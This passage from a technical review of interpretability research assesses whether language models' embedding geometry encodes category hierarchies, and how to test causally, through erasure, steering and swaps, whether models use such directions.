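With the sum, the first relation fails badly, at a cosine of −0.82. This is the relation between "animal" and the step to "mammal", so the example as published doesn't make its main point. The mean repairs it, and the mean is also what step 3 of the theorem's reasoning requires. A member's dot product with the vector has to equal the vector's squared length, and these are 1 and 3 for the sum but 1/3 and 1/3 for the mean. (Subtracting the average vector, as the whitening formula does, would make the cosine between any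 two tokens −0.2 instead of 0. The relations in the last column would still hold.)

The repaired example applies to any hierarchy. If the word vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the mean of the vectors for a category of N words has a squared length of 1/N. Its dot product with the mean of any subset is also 1/N. The category's mean is therefore perpendicular to the difference between it and the mean of any subset, whatever the words mean. Gemma's 256,000 vectors can't all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, but they can come close enough for these relations to hold approximately.

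The critics' argument about emotions is weaker. In an earlier post, *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, they expected "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions, and took their apparent right angle as a sign that something was wrong. Park replied in the comments that the plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, ten times the 0.022 typical of random directions. Opposites also needn't have opposite vectors here, because joy words and sadness words are all emotion words. The difference between the two vectors distinguishes joy words from sadness words.

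### What the controls establish

Park also conceded in the comments that the first version of the paper lacked adequate baselines. The second version added the shuffled vectors as one baseline and, as another, a test that replaces each category's parent with a random category.

With random parents the cosine is far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles. But we'd expect a value far from zero if all unrelated categories were perpendicular, because when a child **c** and a random parent **p** are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between **c** − **p** and **p** is −1/√2 ≈ −0.71. Unlike random parents, real parents have word lists that contain the child's words, and the six-token example shows that this is enough to produce a right angle.

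Shuffling tests this explanation because it leaves the word lists nested. When the estimates use all the words, the shuffled vectors pass the right-angle test as well as the real ones do. Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that a child category's words were no longer all included in its parent's. The cosine for the shuffled vectors then fell to about −0.2, while the cosine for the real ones stayed near 0. They conclude that the right angles reflect the semantic hierarchy.

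A simpler explanation is that the animal and mammal vectors are estimated from separate random samples of words that only partly overlap. Suppose there are 100 animal words, 40 of them mammals. The draw leaves 70 animal words and 28 mammal words, and about 20 of those 28 are also among the 70. After shuffling, the other eight are unrelated to the animal vector, so the average projection of the mammal words onto it falls from 1 to 0.7. If the category vectors are simple means, the cosine is −0.21, close to the published value.

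With the real vectors, those eight words are held-out animals, which project near 1, as the first row of the table shows. The average therefore stays near 1 and the cosine near 0, so the last row mostly repeats the first. The last row is evidence that "animal" is a coherent category, but a random 40 of the 100 animals should pass the test about as well as the mammals do.

The projections of held-out words are much better evidence. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space give values near 0 by default, so a prediction of 0 is easy to meet and a prediction of 1 is not. Shuffling keeps all the vectors and the sizes and nesting of the categories, and it still destroys this result. Gemma's output vectors therefore do encode category membership, even if the right angles prove little. (The test is somewhat easier than it looks, since some held-out words are plurals or capitalised forms of training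 words.)

Nesting also can't explain why the vectors for sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" resemble each other, because neither category's word list contains the other's.

Park and colleagues also report that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle for three categories or a tetrahedron for four, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, so the shape alone is not evidence, though its size may be. One reader of the earlier post drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. This is expected because unrelated vectors largely cancel when averaged, while the members of a real category have something in common.

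### How much depends on whitening

In an appendix, Park and colleagues repeat the test with vectors that they centred but didn't whiten, and the right angles disappear. Their result therefore depends on how they measure angles as well as on Gemma's vectors. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows a similar dependence in image classifiers, where rescaling the representation space changes cosines and nearest neighbours even when the network's function stays the same. More uneven rescaling causes larger changes.

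One could still justify whitening by showing that it helps with another task. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this with 17 language models and four language pairs. They used a rotation to map a concept's direction from one language to the other, then compared it with the concept's direction there, both with and without whitening the two spaces first.

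They also tried a fake whitening, which rescales the space by the same amounts but along random directions. Real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and fake whitening beat it in 51.0%, and both raised the average cosine by only about 0.001. The directions whitening picks out made no measurable difference. The claim about hierarchies uses whitening differently, so this result doesn't refute it, but fake whitening would be a good control there too.

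### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart propose that any match between the geometry and the taxonomy comes from which words appear near each other in text. They counted how often words occur within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia and corrected for how common each word is. On average, the resulting score falls by about 70% with each additional step between two words in WordNet's hierarchy.

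Embedding methods such as word2vec represent words as vectors whose dot products approximate these scores. The main axes of the resulting space are the leading eigenvectors of the table of scores, and each eigenvalue measures how far the words spread along its axis. For example, with four words, the score might be 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for siblings (flower and tree, or bird and fish) and 0.1 for any other pair.

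| Values for flower, tree, bird, fish | What the axis separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Plants from animals | 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Flowers from trees | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Birds from fish | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The broad division between plants and animals comes before the finer ones as long as siblings score higher than more distant pairs. Nava and Wyart prove a general version for regular trees of any depth, with words at every level. They show that if the scores are positive and fall with distance, the dominant axes that separate branches run from the broadest division to the finest. An embedding with limited dimensions keeps the leading axes, so it keeps the broad divisions first.

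To test the prediction, they sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, each with two branches at every node and three levels below the top word. They compared the k leading axes that the theory predicts with the k leading axes of the measured vectors. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, and k/15 on average for random axes. For both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors, the overlap was higher than when they shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary. It was also higher than when they shuffled the 15 vectors within each tree, a stricter control because it keeps the same words and changes only their positions in the tree.

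Only 21 top words had enough descendants for such trees. Using seven-word trees raised the number to 144, and most of them still did better than when words were shuffled within each tree. The result also holds for Gemma without whitening, so it is more robust than the finding of right angles. It was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, although Sakata and colleagues can identify a category's parent from hidden states with a linear map.

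Nava and Wyart then applied Park and colleagues' test of right angles to artificial vectors built only from WordNet distances and the fitted rate of decline. These vectors passed, including with separate 70% samples. The four-word example shows why. If "animal" is the mean of bird and fish, its squared length is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.7. Its dot product with bird is also (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, so "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird". The two values would match for any other sibling score too.

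The artificial vectors contain the hierarchy because they were built from WordNet's distances, so they can't show whether text contains it. The word2vec result is evidence that it does, because word2vec learns only from pairs of nearby words and its training doesn't refer to categories or nesting. Hierarchical geometry can therefore arise without any mechanism that uses the hierarchy.

Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. Their evidence doesn't establish this for Gemma. Co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but training a model to predict text could also produce it for other reasons. A model may also use a geometry that began as a by-product.

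### Controls for a geometric claim

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports three regularities in the hidden layers of trained models. The paper represents each category by the average vector of its members.

- A parent and its child have a cosine of about 0.72.
- The parent and the step to the child have a cosine of about 0.
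- The steps from a parent to two of its children have a cosine of about −0.30.

Averaging could produce the last two results. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the steps from the parent to the children add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. With k children and steps of equal length, the average cosine between two steps is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four children. Four random groups of animals would give the same value, so −0.30 is informative only when compared with the result for random groups.

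Another of their findings includes a suitable comparison with untrained models. When two trained models are aligned by a rotation, the vector from one input to another points in a similar direction in both. For untrained models, the cosine between the two vectors is near zero after the same kind of alignment.

Each control in the table tests a different explanation for an apparent hierarchy.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
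|---|---|
| Shuffle the vectors among all the words | The nesting of the word lists produces the pattern |
| Draw separate training words for each category, keeping all forms of a word together | Shared or nearly identical words produce it |
| Replace the child with equally many random members of the parent | Any part of the parent would do as well |
| Shuffle the vectors within each tree | The words belong together, but not in the taxonomy's order |
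| Use an untrained model | High dimension or the architecture produces it |
| Leave out whitening, then try fake whitening | The way of measuring angles produces it |
| Run the same test on word2vec vectors | Word co-occurrence is enough to produce it |

Every control has to go through the whole procedure, including the estimation of the category vectors, because the baseline isn't always zero. In the examples above it was −0.2, −0.33 and −0.71. It also helps to compare real and control values for each parent-child pair separately, since averages over many pairs can be zero by arithmetic alone.

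The word2vec control differs from the others because the pattern would still be real if word2vec vectors showed it as clearly as Gemma's do. It would then be evidence about the statistics of text rather than about a mechanism in Gemma.

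## Testing whether a named direction changes what the model does

The geometry of a model's vectors could match a taxonomy exactly without affecting the model's output. A named direction is causally faithful only if the model uses the information the direction carries, and testing this requires intervening on the running model.

### Readable but unused

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. From an input x it computes three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

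y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Suppose x is 1 for mammals and −1 for birds.

| Unit | Value for a mammal | Value for a bird | Can a probe read the category? | Change in y if the unit rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | −1 | Yes | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | No | 2 |
| h₃ | 1 | −1 | Yes | 1 |

A probe predicts the category from h₁ without error, but h₁ has an outgoing weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it has the same value for every input but would change the output if someone altered it. Only h₃ both carries the category and affects the output. Probing works equally well on h₁ and h₃, and adding a number to either h₂ or h₃ changes the output, so neither test alone can identify h₃.

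Real networks can carry a lot of unused information. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately) computes 3,072 units and then maps them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations have no effect on anything later.

The table gives the basic interventions for a direction v of length 1, where α is the strength of the push along v and h′ is the hidden state for another input.

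| Intervention | Edited hidden state | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | h − (v·h)v | The model was using something that the edit removed |
| Adding (steering) | h + αv | A push along v can control the output |
| Swapping | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | The output responds when v takes the value it has for another real input |

Swapping h₃ between a mammal and a bird turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, −1), and the output changes from 1 to −1. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone changes nothing.

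### Erasing a category

Removing one direction seldom removes all information about a category, because a new probe can often recover the category from another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed directions repeatedly from BERT's final hidden states. They trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used and trained another on what was left, until a new classifier was barely more accurate than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

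| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

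A probe can easily find where phrases start, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Entity types, such as person and organisation, are the closest property here to a taxonomy. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by almost 11 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 1.4. The last row is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random ones was nearly as harmful.

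In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the directions that encode the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. A property may therefore look unused only because of the kind of input used in the test. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that layers before the final one may already have used phrase boundaries.

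Erasing "mammal" also erases whatever correlates with it, such as having fur. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased property back as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to about its original level for every property except grammatical relations.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. Its eraser is the smallest edit that makes the means equal. For a yes-or-no category, the formula reduces to

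h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where μ is the overall mean, Δμ the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance. The edit measures the category along the discriminant direction w and removes it along the mean difference. In the earlier example with Δμ = (1, 1) and w = (0.25, 4), it moves both class means to (0.5, 0.5) if the classes are equally common.

Erasure that makes the means of members and non-members equal can still leave other differences between them. If non-members all score 0 on some direction and four members score −3, 1, 1 and 1, both means are 0, but a random member still scores higher than a random non-member 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about ranking scores. A nonlinear layer could use such a difference, so an unchanged output after erasure does not prove that the model does not use the category.

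### Steering and AxBench

Researchers usually steer a model towards a category by adding the same vector αv to the hidden state at every position. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing v for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them written to include it. The detection test also contained near misses that used a related word in another sense.

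In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the edit was active. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so an answer that focuses on the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 edit strengths on half the instructions and scored it on the other half.

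| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder unit, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder unit, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
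| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but steers less than half as well. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it. Similarly, using labels to choose an autoencoder unit greatly improves detection but makes steering slightly worse.

Sparse autoencoders have since done better on the benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised pipeline to select and label the units, and the autoencoders came close to LoRA's score, though LoRA itself scored well below a simple prompt. Part of the original gap therefore came from how the units were chosen and labelled, as Wu and colleagues had suspected.

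AxBench measures control over a model's output, which is different from causal faithfulness. A prompt can make a model write about mammals without providing any evidence about a "mammal" direction, and adding a vector can have the same effect through a part of the network that is normally dormant.

### Five hierarchies in four models

Sakata and colleagues tested reading and changing together on taxonomy categories. Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, takes its directions from the model's own derivatives. For the link from Osaka to Japan, it works as follows:

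1. Take the hidden state s at the last token of "Osaka" in a middle layer, and the average hidden state o over the tokens of "Japan" in a later layer.
2. Calculate how the later state responds to small changes in s. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian. Its average over eight examples gives W in the approximation o ≈ Ws + b.
3. Run the approximation backwards with v = W†(o − b), where W† is a low-rank inverse of W. Average v over the examples for Japan and scale it to length 1.
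4. Assign a new place to the parent whose v has the largest dot product with the place's hidden state.

They fit a separate map for each level of each hierarchy. The share of correct assignments is the accuracy. For the score they call causality, they edit the hidden state at the item's last token:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_target − v_original).

To move Paris from France to Germany, for example, the edit subtracts the France direction and adds the Germany direction. The edit succeeds if "Germany" then has a higher probability than "France". The table lists accuracy, then causality, for items that all four models had classified correctly.

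| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

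For organisms, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B differ by only 0.10 in accuracy but by 0.53 in causality. In Qwen3 14B, editing along the direction for "mammal" changed the preferred parent about one time in eight, though anyone who looked only at accuracy, the probe-like score, would conclude that both models have a usable direction.

Sakata and colleagues suggest that the features behind Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear, but results in their appendix point to the prompt format as another explanation. The scores above come from a multiple-choice prompt that lists the possible parents after the item. With plain sentences of the form "X is a", Qwen3 14B's causality rose to 0.47 for organisms and reached 0.78 for people. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.72 for organisms with these sentences. Much of the gap between the models therefore depends on the prompt format. A linear direction does affect Qwen3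 14B's answer, but much less reliably when the prompt lists the possible answers.

The Jacobian-based directions were also not always the best for changing the model. With plain sentences, averaging the members of each category gave a causality of 0.79 for locations in Qwen3 14B, compared with 0.71 for the Jacobian-based directions. The averages were far worse for reading, with an accuracy of 0.43 compared with 0.84.

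Sakata and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B when they fitted the map on one domain's hierarchy and tested it on another's. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply and was close to zero for some pairs of domains.

### What counts as success in these edits

The success rule compares only two probabilities. Suppose "France" falls from 0.60 to 0.01, "Germany" falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and "Belgium" rises to 0.70. The edit counts as a success even though "Germany" has become less likely and the model now answers "Belgium".

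An edit that completely scrambled the probabilities would succeed about half the time, so a score of 0.65 is less impressive than it sounds. Scrambling probably doesn't explain the whole result, because averaged directions scored as low as 0.05 in Llama 3.1 8B. Edits using random directions of the same size would show whether it does, but Sakata and colleagues don't report any. They also don't report side effects, such as whether the edited model still answers other questions about Paris correctly.

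The method computes each direction from one middle layer but applies the edit at every layer. Each layer passes its edited state to the next, so the edits add up. If β were 0.05 and the two directions were perpendicular, 40 layers could move the state by 40 × 0.05 × √2 ≈ 2.8 times its original length. A successful edit of this kind doesn't show at which layer the model uses the category.

Directions based on derivatives can also give heavy weight to dormant parts of a network. In the toy network, the derivative of the output is (0, 2, 1), so the method would use the direction (0, 2, 1)/√5. When we push along this direction, four-fifths of the effect on the output comes through h₂, which never varies on real inputs.

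### RAVEL: changing one attribute and keeping the rest

Intervening on a direction that represents a city's country should not also change the language the model gives for that city. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this requirement. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, each with four to six attributes, such as biological category for the physical objects.

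The intervention is a swap. Suppose the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and a method has found a subspace for "continent". If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, the edited state is

h_Paris + QQᵀ(h_Tokyo − h_Paris).

The model should now answer "Asia". With the same swap, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the other entity's value. The Iso score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay correct, and the final score averages the two. If 80% of swaps change the continent and 60% of the other answers stay correct, the final score is 70%.

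Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on facts it already got right. They edited the residual stream at the entity's last token and reported each method's best layer.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
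| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS trains the subspace directly on swaps, adjusting it until the swaps produce the intended answer. The multi-task version also trains it so that the swaps don't change the other attributes.

Leaving the model unedited would score about 50%, because the target attribute would never change and all the others would stay the same. The autoencoder scored slightly below this baseline, and the best method scored only 10 to 16 points above it. These scores are for a model from 2023. Huang and colleagues advise rerunning the benchmark on each new model, since another architecture or training method could favour a different technique.

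No supervised method could separate certain attributes, notably country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable. Separation also depended on the layer. For a city's country, multi-task DAS found a subspace with a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onward, but the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Testing only layer 8 would have overstated how much Llama 2 mixes the attributes together.

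For a taxonomy, the Iso score can penalise a correct edit. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that consistently treats Paris as a Japanese city should also place it in Asia. RAVEL counts that answer as a failure to isolate "country". Likewise, changing a dog into an eagle ought to change "mammal" to "bird". A test of taxonomic categories needs to specify which answers must change with the edit and which must not.

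### Can a successful swap mislead?

Makelov and colleagues built a toy network to show that a swap can change the output without changing h₃, the unit that carries the category. They swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁, which isn't connected to the output, with h₂, which is normally 0. Replacing a mammal's value along v with a bird's turns (1, 0, 1) into (0, −1, 1). The output becomes 2·(−1) + 1 = −1, the same as if the swap had changed h₃. This happens because mammals and birds differ in h₁, and swapping along v turns that difference into a change in h₂, which does affect the output.

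They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the answer is "Mary". The model uses the order of the names, and swapping this information should make it answer "John". Swapping activations along a direction that DAS found in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the cut was only 13.5%, and swapping the whole layer's activations didn't reduce the preference. In the residual stream, a DAS direction flipped 74.8% of the answers, and further tests supported its role.

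In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that real inputs also vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful direction may well include a disconnected part. For example, when they remove the disconnected part of the toy network's h₃ axis, (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains, and a swap along this vector has only 20% of the original effect. The check would therefore reject the one direction that both sides consider faithful.

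That calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but in this network the rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and a swap along it has the full effect. Rescaling gives the same result for the misleading direction, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction for the check to find. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer would exchange the roles of the faithful and misleading directions.

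The evidence from GPT-2 matters more. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP direction as a failure to find anything because it flipped only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without flipping the answer alone. Both are reasonable readings of a partial effect, but the small number of flipped answers gives little reason to call it a discovery.

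Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model repeat the other input's answer, and it probably won't work for any other pair. A direction for "mammal" should be trained on many animals and tested on different animals.

The toy network also suggests a way to avoid dormant parts. The difference between its mammal and bird means is (2, 0, 2), which leaves out h₂. A swap along it produces (−1, 0, −1), the hidden state of a real bird. Swapping along h₃ alone gives the right output but leaves h₁ at its mammal value, a combination that no input produces. It is therefore worth measuring how far edited states are from those of real inputs, especially if the direction was trained for its effect on the output.

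### Edits that are too large, and edits that fail

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction changes what it writes. In AxBench, stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength made the concept more prominent at first, then less prominent. Results at extreme strengths are weak evidence of how the model normally operates, and TaxoSAE's suppression tests share this weakness.

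An edit that leaves the output unchanged is also ambiguous, because the model may still use the edited direction. Suppose a network stores 1 for mammals and 0 for other animals in both h₁ and h₃, and outputs the larger of the two. Setting either unit alone to 0 leaves the output for a mammal unchanged, so each looks unused, but setting both to 0 changes it. Makelov and colleagues mention this possibility, along with backup components that become active only after an edit disables the usual ones.

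Erasing the category at every layer reduces this problem. The procedure, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing, erases the category from the first layer, computes the next layer from the edited states, erases the category there, and so on. Many edits can do more unintended damage than one, so the random control is essential.

### A test protocol

Suppose a researcher has found directions for "bird", "mammal" and "reptile" and wants to know whether a model uses them when it answers questions about animals.

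1. **Write down the predictions.** If the edit turns a sparrow from a bird into a mammal, the model should say that it feeds its young on milk. Its answers about the sparrow's size and colour should stay the same. Questions about such consequences are better than asking for the category, because a direction may only make the word "mammal" more likely.
2. **Separate the data.** Find the directions with one set of animals and prompts, choose the layer and strength with a second, and report results on a third.
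3. **Swap at one layer first.** Use values from real mammals, and count a success only if the predicted answer becomes the most likely one.
4. **Repeat with control directions.** Use random directions and the direction from "bird" to a sibling, "reptile". All edits should change the hidden state by the same amount.
5. **Vary the strength.** Take the distance between the average bird and the average mammal as 1, and include strengths below and above it.
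6. **Measure side effects.** Ask unrelated questions, and compare the model's predictions on ordinary text before and after the edit.
7. **Change the prompts.** Include both multiple-choice questions and plain sentences.
8. **Erase the category.** Do this at one layer and then at every layer, each time with a random control.

The control in step 4 should match the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models depend on a particular subspace to find a word from its description. They removed the subspace, or kept only it, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to random subspaces of the same dimension. They concluded that the models depend on it. But in a 4,096-dimensional space, a random 200-dimensional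 subspace contains on average only about 5% of a hidden state's squared length, while a subspace chosen from the data may contain most of it. Removing the chosen subspace would then change the hidden state much more than removing a random one.

Step 7 matters because the same category can need a different steering vector in each context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the hidden states of about 1,000 words shifted when the prompt changed, for example from a neutral mention to one about the word's category. The most important single direction explained only 7–15% of the variation in these shifts. A fixed steering vector is therefore an approximation that may work on the prompts used to produce it but fail on others.

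These invented results show how to read a dose curve. The middle columns give the share of questions on which the model switches to the answer for mammals.

| Strength | Bird to mammal | Bird to reptile | Random direction | Unrelated questions still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 55% | 4% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 4% | 91% |
| 8 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 35% |

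The row for strength 1 is the best evidence because the edit is no larger than the natural difference between birds and mammals, the controls have almost no effect, and the model still works. At strength 2 the success rate is higher, but the evidence is weaker because the edit exceeds that difference. At strength 8 the edit mostly breaks the model.

| Outcome | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A probe works, but no edit changes the answers | "The category is readable at this layer, and we found no evidence that the model uses it." |
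| Random directions of equal size work as well | "The model is sensitive to disturbances at this layer." |
| The sibling direction produces the same answers | "The direction affects answers about animals but is not specific to mammals." |
| The edit works only at strengths well above 1 | "Pushing along this direction can control the output." |
| The edit works for one kind of prompt | "The direction affects the answers to this kind of prompt." |
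| Swaps work at normal strength on unseen animals and prompts, and the controls and side effects are small | "The model's answers depend on information along this direction." |
| Erasing the category at every layer also removes the ability, and random erasure doesn't | "The model needs linearly readable information about the category, or something closely correlated with it, for this task." |
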